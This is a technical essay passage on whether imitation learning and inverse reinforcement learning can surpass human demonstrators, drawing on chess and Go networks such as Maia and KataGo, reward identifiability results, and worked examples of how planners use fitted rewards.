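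The lowest temperature only approximates the modal policy here, because it selects the most likely next character rather than the most likely move. Suppose 30 per cent of players push a pawn to e4, 25 per cent play one knight move, 20 per cent play another, and the rest play various other moves. Chess notation writes knight moves with an initial N, so N is the first character 45 per cent of the time, and the network moves a knight even though the pawn push is more common than either knight move.

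Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at the 1500 cap to a lack of diversity. They suggest that a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player with noise added, but that a 1500-rated player does not play like a noisy 2000-rated player. As evidence, they found that the entropy of players' choices in common positions, scaled by the number of legal moves, falls as the cap rises.

The evidence is thin, because there are only three datasets and few middlegame positions recur often enough to measure. Entropy also doesn't determine whether the most common move is the best one. The 40/20/20/20 split has an entropy of 1.92 bits. If 45 per cent of players make the same error, 40 per cent find the best move and the rest split equally among fifteen other moves, the entropy is higher, at 2.04 bits, but the modal policy is wrong. The failure may also have been due to the networks' capacity, since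 none of the three got clearly past 1500, which might have been the limit for a network of that size playing without a board.

The paper's other experiments are less demanding. In an artificial classification task with five noisy experts, a linear model beat the best expert when the experts' errors were diverse and the temperature was low. Several language models also answered reading-comprehension questions better at lower temperatures, but that test did not compare them with the people whose writing they had learned from. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

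### Experts who differ in what they know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests this mechanism more cleanly, using made-up facts, and calls it skill denoising. Each simulated expert believes a random share of the true facts and false versions of the rest, and writes paragraphs stating those beliefs. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, learns from the paragraphs. With 100 experts who each knew 20 per cent of the facts, GPT-2 answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly at temperature zero. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts. Adding experts helps because they err independently, which spreads the false answers more thinly.

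The paper also describes skill selection, through which a sampled clone can beat every expert without a change of temperature. The proof that this is impossible assumed that each expert is equally likely to have produced any given example, but people tend to write about what they know. Suppose two chess players supply equal numbers of positions, with Ann supplying 90 per cent of the open positions and Ben 90 per cent of the closed ones. Each finds the best move 80 per cent of the time in the familiar kind of position and 40 per cent in the other. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds, each player scores 60 per cent. The clone copies the stronger player for each kind of position 90 per cent of the time, so it scores 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 76 per cent.

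For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that this kind of transcendence requires

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

where r is an expert's expected reward on an input, g is the probability that the input came from that expert, and E averages over the test. In words, the better expert on a topic must also supply more of the data on it. That is necessary but not sufficient. Writing out the clone's reward shows that the left side must exceed the gap between the two experts' average rewards, or the clone will beat only the weaker one.

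The clone's advantage depends on which positions are tested. It plays better than Ann or Ben across the full range, but each of them also scores 76 per cent on the positions they actually reach, so the clone has no advantage over them there.

A third mechanism, skill generalization, applies when answering a question requires combining several facts and no single expert knows them all. The training data contain no examples of such questions, so the clone's answer depends on how the network generalizes.

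Abreu and colleagues doubt that denoising alone will be enough outside the laboratory, because people who know little about a topic often share the same misconceptions. So whether the modal policy beats real players depends on how often those players make the same mistakes.

### Maia and the human-imitating Go networks

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, nine networks that predict human chess moves. Each network learned from 12 million Lichess games between players in one 100-point rating band, with bands running from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999. The network receives the position and the last six moves by each player. Without searching ahead, it outputs the move it estimates players in its band are most likely to make.

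The networks matched 46 to 53 per cent of the moves that players in these bands made. Stockfish matched at most 41 per cent, and Leela, which learned by playing against itself, at most 46 per cent. Adding a short search to Maia lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Most of the networks were most accurate on players rated slightly above their own band. The one for the 1100 band did best on players rated 1200–1299, matching 50.8 per cent of their moves. This would make sense if the most common move at a given level is better than the typical move. It could also happen because good moves are easier to predict.

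Comparing Maia with Stockfish gives more direct evidence. The deepest-searching version of Stockfish in the study chose the same move as 1900-rated players in 41 per cent of positions, as 1100-rated players in about 36 per cent, and as Maia's network for the 1100 band in 42 per cent. So the weakest players' most common move matched a strong program's choice about as often as the actual moves of players rated 800 points higher. The comparison is approximate because the 42 per cent figure covers positions from all the rating bands. The networks for the 1100 and 1900 bands chose the same move in 65 per cent of positions.

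A player can often agree with Stockfish and still play weakly, since one lost queen can outweigh many good moves. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that every Maia network plays above the band it learned from. They compare the 1100 network to a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. On Lichess, that network has had ratings of 1510 in rapid games, 1459 in the faster blitz format and 1520 in bullet, which is faster still. These ratings are 260 to 321 points above the top of its training band.

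The vote may not account for all of that gain. The training data left out moves that players made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, so the network did not learn from their most rushed play. The people who choose to play a bot may also differ from the site's other players. Having the same network sample its moves would isolate the effect of the vote, but these ratings don't include that comparison. If the networks for the 1500 and 1900 bands also outplay their demonstrators, there is still useful diversity at 1500, which weakens Zhang and colleagues' explanation for their failed cap.

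KataGo, an open-source Go program, has a similar network. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, it dates from July 2024 and predicts the moves of players of all ranks and periods. The KataGo release notes for version 1.15.0 show how its predictions change with rank. For a 20 kyu player, a near-beginner, it predicts a move that simply follows the opponent's last one. At 9 dan, the highest rank shown, the most likely move is a strike at a specific weak point, which analysis confirms is one of the best moves available.

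The notes compare these predictions to a top player's "first instinct with no reading", where reading means working out sequences of moves in advance. Strong players do read, so according to the notes the network will predict them less accurately. This limitation comes from the network rather than the vote, because the network's most likely move may not be the player's if the player's choice depends on a calculation the network cannot reproduce. *KataGo v1.15.x*, a forum thread announcing the release, says that earlier bots of this kind learned from games on a Go server or from collections of professional games, and that some reached 4 or 5 dan without search, which is a strong amateur level but well below professional.

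According to the same thread, the predicted professional openings change sharply around 2017 and 2018, when self-taught programs were upending opening theory. Go professionals changed their approach to invading the corner at the 3-3 point. If the newer play is better, the earlier professionals shared a misjudgement, and no vote among them could have corrected it.

### Errors that chess players share

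Some chess mistakes are so common that a vote among players would still choose them. Anderson and colleagues report in their announcement that when a player makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen where the opponent can take it for nothing, Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time. In those cases the modal policy, as Maia estimates it, makes the same blunder. They also describe a tempting but wrong pawn move that the networks predict players will stop making at a rating of around 1500. A vote among players below that rating would choose the mistake.

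McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg looked for shared mistakes in positions that had occurred more than ten times. They counted a move as a blunder if it cut the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points, and trained networks to identify positions in which more than 10 per cent of players had blundered. On a test set split evenly between these positions and others, the best network classified 77 per cent correctly. Mistakes therefore cluster in recognisable positions. But 10 per cent is far below the share a move normally needs to be the most common choice, and the players who blundered may have played different moves.

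In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) measured human error in chess using a tablebase, which lists the result of perfect play from every position with at most six pieces. A tablebase is more reliable than a chess engine, which can misjudge a position. They counted a move as a blunder only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Their data contained 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on an internet server and 880,000 by the world's strongest players in tournaments.

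The proportion of legal moves that were blunders predicted mistakes much better than the player's rating did. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often when 90 per cent of the legal moves were blunders than players rated 1200 did when 30 per cent were. The overall rates roughly fit a simple model in which amateurs are about 15 times as likely to choose any given safe move as any given blunder, and tournament players about 100 times as likely.

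If that model described individual moves, the modal policy would never blunder in these endings. With twenty legal moves of which only one is safe, amateurs would choose the safe move 15 times in 34, or 44 per cent of the time, and each of the nineteen blunders about 3 per cent of the time. Most players would blunder, but the safe move would still be the most common choice. However, the researchers fitted the model to the total rate of blundering, which would be the same if all the players who blundered had chosen the same move.

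The study's most surprising finding is that stronger players did not always blunder less. Among positions that recurred thousands of times, the blunder rate fell with rating in some, hardly changed in several others, and rose in several more. The stronger players do not seem to have been sacrificing a short-term advantage for a later one. In the examples, the player to move had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so there was nothing to gain by giving up the win.

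Random slips should become rarer as players improve. A mistake that becomes more common with skill probably comes from something stronger players have learned, perhaps a rule of thumb that usually works but fails in these positions. The study does not identify the cause. Restricting the vote to stronger players would reduce the share of correct votes in such cases. The published results do not show that a blunder is the most common move in any of these positions. Maia's wrong pawn move is closer to a case where the most common move is a mistake, but the evidence there is a network's prediction, not a count of players.

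### Games that reward unpredictability

In all these examples a move has the same value whether or not the opponent expects it, but this is not true of games in which players move simultaneously or hide information from each other. Suppose someone plays rock 34 per cent of the time and paper and scissors 33 per cent each. An opponent who knows these figures and always plays paper will average only 0.01 more wins than losses per game. The modal policy always plays rock, so the same opponent would beat it every game.

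Poker is a less extreme example. Suppose the pot contains $100, and a player is equally likely to hold a hand that is certain to win or a worthless one. The player can check or bet $50, and the opponent, who cannot see the hand, can call a bet or fold. The best strategy is to bet every winning hand and bluff with one worthless hand in three. A capable opponent calls two bets in three, which makes bluffing and checking equally profitable with a worthless hand. The player collects an average of $133 with a winning hand and nothing with a worthless one, or about $67 overall.

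The modal policy never bluffs, because this player checks two worthless hands out of three. It still averages $67 against an opponent who keeps calling two bets in three, but only $50 against one who notices the pattern and folds to every bet. A sampled clone keeps averaging $67 because it bluffs as often as the player does. The plurality condition cannot help the modal policy here, because no single action is best and the player's skill lies in the probabilities, which the modal policy discards.

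In chess, Go and shogi, both players can see the whole position, so optimal play never requires randomness. But predictability can still hurt an imperfect player. An opponent who has beaten the modal policy once can win again by repeating the same moves, because the policy will give the same replies.

Always choosing the most likely action can fail badly even without an opponent. Suppose a person starts an Atari game by pressing a button after an irregular wait, with a 2 per cent chance of pressing it on any given frame. A clone that samples from the person's action probabilities starts the game after about fifty frames on average. A clone that always takes the most likely action waits on every frame and never starts, unless its state records how long it has waited and the person eventually becomes more likely to press the button than to wait.

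## Which reward function unlimited demonstrations select

Whether IRL behaves differently from a clone depends on which reward function best fits unlimited demonstrations. That function varies between families of IRL because they assume different rules for how the demonstrator chooses moves given a reward. The examples below reuse the chess position in which players push a pawn 45 per cent of the time, develop a knight 35 per cent and castle 20 per cent.

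### Demonstrators who get a bonus for randomness

Entropy-regularised IRL assumes that the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. Write f(s, a) for the reward for taking action a in state s, and λ for the weight of the bonus. The demonstrator maximises the average of

Σ γᵗ [f(sₜ, aₜ) + λ × entropy of the choice in state sₜ]

The best policy under this objective gives every action some probability and gives better actions more:

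- π(a|s) = exp([Q(s, a) − V(s)]/λ)
- Q(s, a) = f(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]
- V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ), with the sum over all actions

E is the average over the next state s′. The last line is a smoothed maximum of Q that approaches the ordinary maximum as λ shrinks to zero.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards lead to a given policy. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Their Theorem 1 states that exactly one reward makes π the optimal policy and v its value function:

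f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

The formula is the policy equation rearranged. Taking logarithms gives λ log π = Q − V, and writing out Q and solving for f gives the formula. It works for every v. With this reward and V = v, Q(s, a) becomes λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Because the probabilities add up to 1, the smoothed maximum of these values is v(s), so V = v solves the equations. It is also the only solution. Cao and colleagues show that the largest excess of V over v can be at most γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, the excess cannot be positive, and the same argument shows that V cannot fall below v.

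For the chess position, let λ be 1 and γ be 0.9, and suppose that each move leads to one known position. Here are two of the infinitely many rewards that fit:

| Move | Frequency | Reward if v is 0 everywhere | A different v for the next position | Reward with that v, if v is 1 now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn push | 45% | −0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Knight move | 35% | −1.05 | 1 | −0.95 |
| Castling | 20% | −1.61 | 2 | −2.41 |

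With v at 0, the player doesn't care about the future and likes pushing pawns for its own sake. With the other v, the player believes castling leads to the best position but dislikes castling so much that they still choose it least often. Both rewards predict 45/35/20 exactly, so further games from the same environment cannot distinguish them.

The theorem places no condition on the quality of the policy. Suppose the pawn push loses by force. The formula still produces a reward under which pushing the pawn 45 per cent of the time is optimal behaviour, and the blunder counts as a matter of taste. No model can predict the moves better than their true frequencies do, so no rival explanation can overtake this one as the data grow. A reward for winning alone would normally make a losing move rare and would therefore fit worse. (The requirement of positive probabilities matters little. A move that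 nobody ever makes would need a reward of minus infinity, but a large enough fine makes it as rare as one likes.)

Counting unknowns gives the same result. With 1,000 states and 30 actions in each, a reward function has 30,000 numbers. The policy provides only 29,000 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The remaining 1,000 are the values of v.

Cao and colleagues also point out that the standard maximum-entropy model of whole trajectories amounts to holding v constant. Many IRL methods therefore tacitly assume a myopic demonstrator, who cares only about the immediate reward. Since any v fits, this assumption doesn't reduce predictive accuracy, even if the real player was thinking twenty moves ahead.

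Theorem 1 splits IRL into a statistical problem and an algebraic one. The statistical problem is estimating π, which is imitation learning, and if states recur, counting is enough. The algebraic problem is converting π into a reward, which the formula does without using any more data. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) turn this into a procedure that fits the policy by penalised maximum likelihood, which they describe as equivalent to behaviour cloning, and then computes a reward from it. They extend the characterisation to continuous states and add a least-squares criterion to select one reward. The criterion gives the procedure a definite target, but they caution that it selects a representative of the compatible rewards and does not remove the ambiguity by itself.

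Other methods search for the reward directly and still end up with the demonstrator's policy. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Overparameterization* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studies one that uses a neural network to represent the reward and looks for the reward whose entropy-regularised optimal policy gives the recorded actions the highest likelihood. Each step adjusts the network to raise the reward along a recorded trajectory and lower it along one from the learner's current policy. If the reward can take a separate value for every state and action, these adjustments cancel on average only when the learner visits each state and takes each action there as often as the demonstrator does, which is also the condition that adversarial imitation aims for. The paper proves convergence to a global optimum for sufficiently wide two-layer networks. With a flexible reward,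 better optimisation makes the learner match the demonstrator more closely, including the demonstrator's mistakes.

### Boltzmann-rational demonstrators

Bayesian IRL starts with a prior over reward functions and gives more probability to those that better predict the demonstrations. One common version assumes that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational and chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), where Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Such a demonstrator can make mistakes now but evaluates actions as if it will make none later. It chooses at random when β is zero and nearly always chooses the best action when β is large.

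This model has an ordinary maximum where the entropy-regularised one has a smoothed maximum, so Theorem 1 does not apply to it. A similar construction does the job. (The derivation is worked out here and does not come from a published paper.) Start with any policy π that gives every action positive probability, and let c(s) be any function of the state:

1. Define Q(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + c(s).
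2. Define r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max Q(s′, a′)], with the maximum over the next actions a′.

Moving the last term to the other side gives Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)], the equation that defines the optimal values for the reward r. With finitely many states and γ below 1, it has only one solution, so Q is Q*. Under the Boltzmann rule, the probability of action a is then proportional to π(a|s) exp(βc(s)). The factor exp(βc(s)) is the same for every action in the state, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalized and leaves π(a|s).

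If c is chosen so that the best value in every state is zero, the reward is (1/β) log[π(a|s)/π(m|s)], where m is the most common action in that state. With β at 1, the pawn push gets a reward of 0, the knight move −0.25 and castling −0.81. Every move except the demonstrator's most common one is penalised, and rarer moves are penalised more. Under any choice of c, the most common action has the highest value in every state, so a planner that optimises r perfectly always takes that action.

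A Bayesian learner might assign this contrived reward a low probability at first because its prior favours simpler rewards. Suppose castling is the best move, a reward for winning predicts frequencies of 25/25/50, and the prior makes that reward a billion times as probable as the contrived one. Each recorded choice favours the contrived reward by 0.20 in log-likelihood on average, which is the KL divergence between the true and predicted frequencies. The natural logarithm of a billion is 20.7, so the two rewards become equally probable after about 104 choices.

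That calculation underestimates how many choices the contrived reward needs, because covering all of chess requires a description of how people play in every position. If the description takes 800 million bits, the size of a network with 50 million 16-bit parameters, and a simple prior penalises each bit by a factor of two, the contrived reward needs about 2.8 billion choices at the same rate to become as probable as the simpler one. A preference for simple rewards can therefore decide the outcome in any experiment that someone could run. In the limit that Christiano described, the contrived reward still becomes more probable unless the prior excludes contrived rewards altogether. Even in that limit, the prior influences c, because rewards that differ only in c predict equally well.

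### Rewards chosen to maximise agreement

Cannell's equations in the 2015 thread describe a demonstrator who always takes the action with the largest Q. Taken literally, they cannot explain the 45/35/20 split in the chess position, because a player who always makes the best move would not play three different moves unless all three were equally good. One solution is to find the reward whose optimal policy matches the recorded actions most often.

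This is zero-one loss again, except that a planner now derives the policy from a reward fitted to the data. Agreement is therefore highest when the policy takes the demonstrator's most common action in each state. Some reward always produces this policy, such as one that gives 1 for the most common action in each state and 0 for any other. The planner reaches the maximum total of 1/(1 − γ) only by taking the most common action every time, because later steps cannot make up for a step that earns 0. If the reward function is unrestricted, maximising agreement therefore selects the modal action in every state that the demonstrator reaches, leaving ties aside.

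Modelling the demonstrator as rational apart from occasional slips gives the same result. In this model, the player takes the optimal action except that, with probability ε, they pick a legal move uniformly at random. Recorded moves that match the optimal policy are therefore more likely than those that don't. Maximising likelihood means maximising the number of matches, so the most common move is treated as "rational" and the rest as slips. For this family of models, Christiano's claim about the modal policy holds exactly as stated.

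If agreement means only that the recorded action is among the optimal ones, however, a constant reward scores 100 per cent, because it makes every action optimal. Cao and colleagues call this a pathological solution known since the 1990s. They note that Ng and Russell's 2000 method, one of the earliest in machine learning, assumes a deterministic optimal policy and picks the reward that separates that policy most clearly from the alternatives.

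Methods that require the recorded move to beat its rivals by a margin can also fail when the demonstrator randomises. One such method penalises the learner by the amount that the recorded move's value falls short of its best rival's value plus 1. If all three chess moves have equal value, the penalty is 1 every time. If the pawn push is worth 1 more than the others, the penalty is 0 when the pawn push is recorded and 2 otherwise, which averages 1.10. Whenever no move has a majority, equal values give the lowest average penalty, so the fitted reward expresses no preference. For the club player from the first example, who captured a pawn 60 per cent of the time, favouring the most common move lowers the average to 0.80, and the method does select it. Methods that count matches therefore converge to the modal policy, but not every method that tries to make the demonstrator look optimal does.

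### What a rich state space permits

All the rewards constructed so far depend on both the state and the action, whereas Cannell's reward R(s′) depends only on the state the player arrives in. Because his states are complete histories, setting R(s′) = f(s, a) turns any of these rewards into one that depends only on the state.

The simplest case is Christiano's reward, which is 1 for the predicted human action and 0 for any other. He observed that if the human plans imperfectly, this reward can fit the data arbitrarily well, while a model of the human as a perfect planner fits worse and worse by comparison. This reward is enough for a demonstrator who nearly always does the same thing in the same state. It is inaccurate for the chess players because it gives the knight move and castling the same reward of 0, although players choose the knight move much more often. Setting the reward to log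 π(a|s) removes this error.

Researchers have deliberately used a reward close to Christiano's. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues describe a 2019 method by Reddy and colleagues that assigns a reward of 1 for matching the expert's demonstrations and 0 for all other behaviour, then applies reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. This is a reasonable way to imitate an expert, but the reward does not explain what the expert wants.

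A poorer description of states changes the result, as in this invented game. A player starts equally often on square X and square Y, then steps to square P or square Q, where the game ends. The reward depends only on the final square. The player steps to P 80 per cent of the time from X but only 40 per cent from Y. Under the Boltzmann model, the odds of choosing P over Q depend on the difference between their rewards, so the model must predict the same odds from both starting squares. The best fit is a 60 per cent chance of P from each.

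P therefore receives the higher reward, and a planner that maximises it steps to P from both squares, whereas the modal policy steps to Q from Y. IRL does not converge to the modal policy here even with unlimited data, because the reward cannot represent a preference for Q that applies only at Y. The learner uses the evidence from X to override the most common choice at Y. This corrects a mistake if P really is better, but introduces one if the player had a reason to treat the two cases differently. If the state also records where the player came from, the reward can fit 80 per cent and 40 per cent exactly, and the planner follows the modal policy again.

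Cao and colleagues give the general condition for entropy-regularised demonstrators. A reward that depends only on the current state can explain a policy if and only if a single function v satisfies

λ log[π(a|s)/π(b|s)] = γ (E[v(s′) after a] − E[v(s′) after b])

for every state s and every pair of actions a and b. With 1,000 states and 30 actions there are 29,000 independent comparisons to satisfy and only 1,000 values of v to adjust, so most policies fail. In exchange, such a reward is much easier to pin down. If transitions are deterministic and a chain of shared predecessors links all the states, a policy that passes the test determines the reward up to an added constant. (Two states share a predecessor if a player in some third state could move to either.) If the policy fails, Cao and colleagues suggest choosing the v that makes the reward depend on the action as little as possible.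 The resulting reward may look more natural, but it still comes from Theorem 1 and still makes the demonstrator's policy optimal, errors and all.

Other restrictions work the same way. In a task with a fixed number of steps, one can require the reward function to be the same at every step. If the final payoff is known, the actions have varied enough effects, and some unchanging reward fits, then the way the player's choices change as the end approaches determines the reward up to a constant. One can also require a single reward to explain behaviour in two environments. Cao and colleagues prove that if the environments differ enough in their transitions or discount factors, at most one reward fits both policies, again up to a constant. If a human's mistakes do not follow the assumed model, there could easily be no reward that fits both, which would show that something was wrong with the model.

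A rich state space removes each of these constraints. A full history includes the number of moves so far, so the reward may change from one step to the next. If the history also reveals which environment the player is in, the reward can differ between environments, and Theorem 1 applies to each separately. A state space is "sufficiently rich" for Christiano's purposes when the reward for one choice never has to equal the reward for another. A large state space is not enough on its own, because the class of rewards can also impose restrictions. If that class includes only rewards for winning, the argument for perfect fit no longer applies, even when the states are full histories.

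### Min-max IRL and maximum likelihood

The constructions above show that a flexible reward can fit the demonstrator perfectly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove the stronger result that, for a family of methods, the procedure for selecting a reward minimises the same loss as behavioural cloning, whether or not the reward is flexible.

They analyse min-max IRL, which looks for the reward under which the demonstrator comes closest to the best possible policy. It underlies both maximum causal entropy IRL and Ho and Ermon's adversarial imitation. For a task with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, let J*(r) be the highest average total of reward plus randomness bonus that any policy can achieve under r. The loss on a recorded game is J*(r) minus the reward the demonstrator collected. Raising every reward by the same amount doesn't change the loss, because J*(r) and the demonstrator's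 total rise equally.

With unlimited data, min-max IRL over any class of rewards is equivalent to log-loss imitation over the policies that are optimal, bonus included, for some reward in that class. Conversely, log-loss imitation over any class P of policies, such as those a particular network can represent, is equivalent to min-max IRL over the rewards λ log p(a|s) for all p in P, with any amount of data. These are the rewards that Theorem 1 gives when v is 0 everywhere. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call them myopic and write the class as β log P, where β is the weight of the bonus (λ here) and is unrelated to the β of the Boltzmann model.

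The proof adds up the policy equation over a game. At each step, λ log p(a|s) equals the reward, plus the expected value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. The actual next state may turn out better or worse than expected, and the difference is luck. When we sum over the game, the value of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel. This leaves

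min-max loss + luck = λ × log loss

where luck also includes the difference between the starting state and the average one. Luck averages zero by definition, so over endless games the min-max loss is simply λ times the log loss. The IRL learner's excess loss is then λ times its excess KL divergence from the demonstrator's distribution over games, and everything that holds for the limit of a clone with the same policies available holds for the IRL learner. If a reward in the class can explain the demonstrator exactly, the learner reproduces the full 45/35/20 distribution.

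With a finite record, luck may not average out. If the opponents blundered often in the recorded games, the demonstrator collected more reward than the same moves would earn on average, and min-max loss attributes the excess to the demonstrator's play. Log loss depends only on the demonstrator's own choices. The two losses coincide for any amount of data if the environment is deterministic and the starting state is fixed, because then there is no luck. They also coincide in a random environment for the class λ log P, because v is 0 for these rewards, so every state is equally valuable and no outcome is luckier than another.

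Randomness also creates a choice between easy computation and efficient use of data. The min-max loss is convex in the reward, so every local minimum is global, but log loss is not convex. In a two-step example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour with a single recorded trajectory, two rewards have log losses of about 1.29 and 1.48, while the reward halfway between them has a log loss of 1.64. However, randomness adds noise to min-max estimates, so they may need more games to reach the same accuracy. It is still an open question whether any algorithm for random environments avoids both problems.

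### What IRL can still gain with finite data

Although IRL and cloning are equivalent in the limit, IRL could approach that limit with fewer demonstrations because a reward can be much simpler than the policy it leads to. If the demonstrator is optimal for a weighted sum of d known features plus the randomness bonus, and the environment is deterministic, the learner's squared Hellinger distance from the demonstrator shrinks in proportion to d/n, where n is the number of games. Foster and colleagues obtained the same rate for cloned policies whose log-probabilities are built from d features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that, leaving computation aside, IRL is preferable when a few features describe the reward but the policy is hard to write down directly, and cloning is preferable when the policy is simple and no available reward explains it.

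Chess seems to favour IRL because the reward "win the game" is very short, while good play takes a large network to represent. But this advantage depends on the demonstrator playing like the planner in the IRL model, who plans perfectly but has a preference for randomness. A club player does not play this way, so a reward for winning would leave a mismatch between predicted and actual moves that more games cannot remove.

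IRL can also use knowledge of the environment, which ordinary cloning does not use. If the learner considers a class of rewards that includes the one it will be judged on, it only has to match the demonstrator's average total under the rewards in that class. In chess, a learner judged on its winning rate could match the demonstrator's rate without making the same moves. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the learner's shortfall by twice the largest error in estimating these averages, plus a term proportional to the weight of the randomness bonus. The first term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The second remains even with unlimited data unless the bonus shrinks as the record grows.

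The difference can be large in control tasks with continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that in these tasks, the errors of cloning and similar methods that ignore the environment's dynamics can grow exponentially with the length of the task in the worst case. The IRL bound avoids that growth as long as the class of rewards is small enough for its averages to be estimated well. A class that contains a separate reward for every possible history is far too large for that, so IRL loses most of its advantage on a limited record when it is flexible enough to fit any demonstrator. All of these bounds measure how far the learner falls short of the demonstrator, and none guarantees that it will do better.

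## What a planner does with the fitted reward

Whether Christiano's claim holds depends on how the planner uses the fitted reward. Under the Boltzmann model, exact planning gives the modal policy, as he said. Under the entropy-regularised model, the result depends on whether the planner keeps the demonstrator's bonus for randomness.

### Keeping or dropping the randomness bonus

Every reward that fits an entropy-regularised demonstrator is λ log π(a|s) plus terms in an arbitrary function v. The v terms cancel over a whole game, as explained below. The remaining term, λ log π(a|s), is zero for an action that the demonstrator always takes and more negative for rarer actions.

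The demonstrator's policy is optimal for the fitted reward plus the entropy bonus, so a planner that maximizes their sum behaves like a cloned policy that samples its actions.

Without the bonus, the planner maximises the average of Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ). If the game is finite and involves no chance or discounting, this sum is the log probability that the demonstrator would produce the whole sequence of actions. The planner then picks the sequence the demonstrator is most likely to produce, which need not begin with the most likely first action.

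A programmer can also mix the two approaches by calculating Q with the bonus and then always taking the action with the highest Q. Since π is proportional to exp(Q/λ), that action is the demonstrator's most common one, which gives the modal policy. The same fitted reward can therefore lead to the sampled clone, the modal policy or the most likely sequence, depending on the planner.

Cannell wanted to remove noise and planning limits from the recovered model, which here means dropping the bonus. That makes sense if the bonus represents carelessness, but less so if the person likes variety.

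### The most likely first choice and the most likely lunch

In an invented example, a person has lunch at a food hall on 60 per cent of days (choice A) and at a café on the other 40 per cent (choice B). The food hall has ten stalls, which the person visits equally often. At the café, the person orders soup 90 per cent of the time and salad 10 per cent. The food hall is the more common first choice, but soup is the most common lunch, at 36 per cent of all days compared with 6 per cent for each stall.

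Suppose the person's choices follow the entropy-regularised model with λ = 1 and no discounting. The worth of a lunch is then the logarithm of its probability, up to an additive constant. If we set the worth of a lunch from any stall to 0, every lunch is worth ln(probability/0.06). The table also gives the values we would infer from the same record using the Boltzmann model with β = 1.

| Lunch | Share of days | Worth, entropy-regularised model | Worth, Boltzmann model |
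|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the ten stalls | 6% | 0 | 0 |
| Soup at the café | 36% | 1.79 | −0.41 |
| Salad at the café | 4% | −0.41 | −2.60 |

In the entropy-regularised model, the person prefers soup to anything at the food hall but usually goes to the food hall for the variety. Choosing evenly among ten stalls earns a bonus of ln 10, or 2.30. The café is worth 1.90, including its smaller bonus. The difference of 0.41 gives odds of 1.5 to 1, which matches the observed 60/40 split. A planner without the bonus gains nothing from the choice of ten stalls, so it chooses soup every day.

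The modal policy always goes to the food hall and scores 0. The person and a sampled clone both average 0.63, while the planner scores 1.79. IRL beats both kinds of copy in this example, with unlimited data and no restriction on the reward. This is a counterexample to the strong reading of Christiano's conjecture, in which all models in the literature converge to the modal policy. Even if the planner keeps the bonus, it reproduces the person's own mixture of lunches, which is not the modal policy either. Cao and colleagues trace the link between IRL and maximum causal entropy to work by Ziebart in 2010, so such models existed when Christiano wrote.

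The counterexample can hold even if the planner keeps part of the bonus. If the planner gives the bonus a weight of μ instead of 1, each lunch has a probability proportional to its original probability raised to the power 1/μ. The café becomes the more common choice once μ falls below about 0.8. Discounting matters only if it is severe. A planner without the bonus prefers the café unless γ is below about 0.18, which gives the second choice little weight.

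The conjecture would hold here if each complete lunch counted as a single action, because the modal policy would then choose soup, as the planner does. But this changes the meaning of "most likely human action", and it doesn't work in games with chance or an opponent, where a player cannot commit to a whole sequence of actions in advance.

The Boltzmann model leads to the opposite recommendation from the same record. It has no bonus for variety, so the 60/40 split must mean that the best lunch at the food hall is worth more than the best lunch at the café, and the planner goes to the food hall. Both models predict the record perfectly, so more data from the same situation cannot settle which recommendation is right.

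### When the planner makes things worse

Now suppose the person behaves the same way but has a different goal. Any lunch at the food hall is worth 1, and any lunch at the café is worth 0. The person goes to the café two days out of five and orders soup there, both out of habit.

| Policy | Score if the person fits the entropy-regularised model | Score if only the food hall has any value |
|---|---|---|
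| Modal policy | 0 | 1 |
| The person, or a sampled clone | 0.63 | 0.6 |
| Planner using the entropy-regularised reward, without the bonus | 1.79 | 0 |

The record is identical in both cases, so the learner fits the same reward and the planner orders the same soup. This nearly triples the person's score if the person fits the model, but turns an occasional mistake into a permanent one if going to the café is a habit. The planner's advantage depends on an assumption about why the person goes to the café, and the learner cannot check that assumption against these data.

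The same problem can be worse in longer games. The planner receives a penalty of −log π(a|s) for every action, so it favours situations in which the demonstrator is predictable, where the likely action has a penalty close to zero. It also favours short games, because the penalties stop when the game ends.

Suppose chess players resign in a certain position 1 per cent of the time, and that their most common move in every later position has a probability of 45 per cent. The fitted reward for resigning is ln 0.01, or −4.6. The reward for playing on is at most ln 0.45, or −0.80, per move, which comes to −32 over forty moves, so the planner resigns. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total for playing on is about −7.9, and the planner still resigns. This is the right decision under the entropy-regularised model, in which players play on the other 99 per cent of the time because they enjoy having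 many moves to choose from. Anyone who knows that chess players want to win would reject that explanation, but the record of moves does not rule it out.

### Potential shaping and new environments

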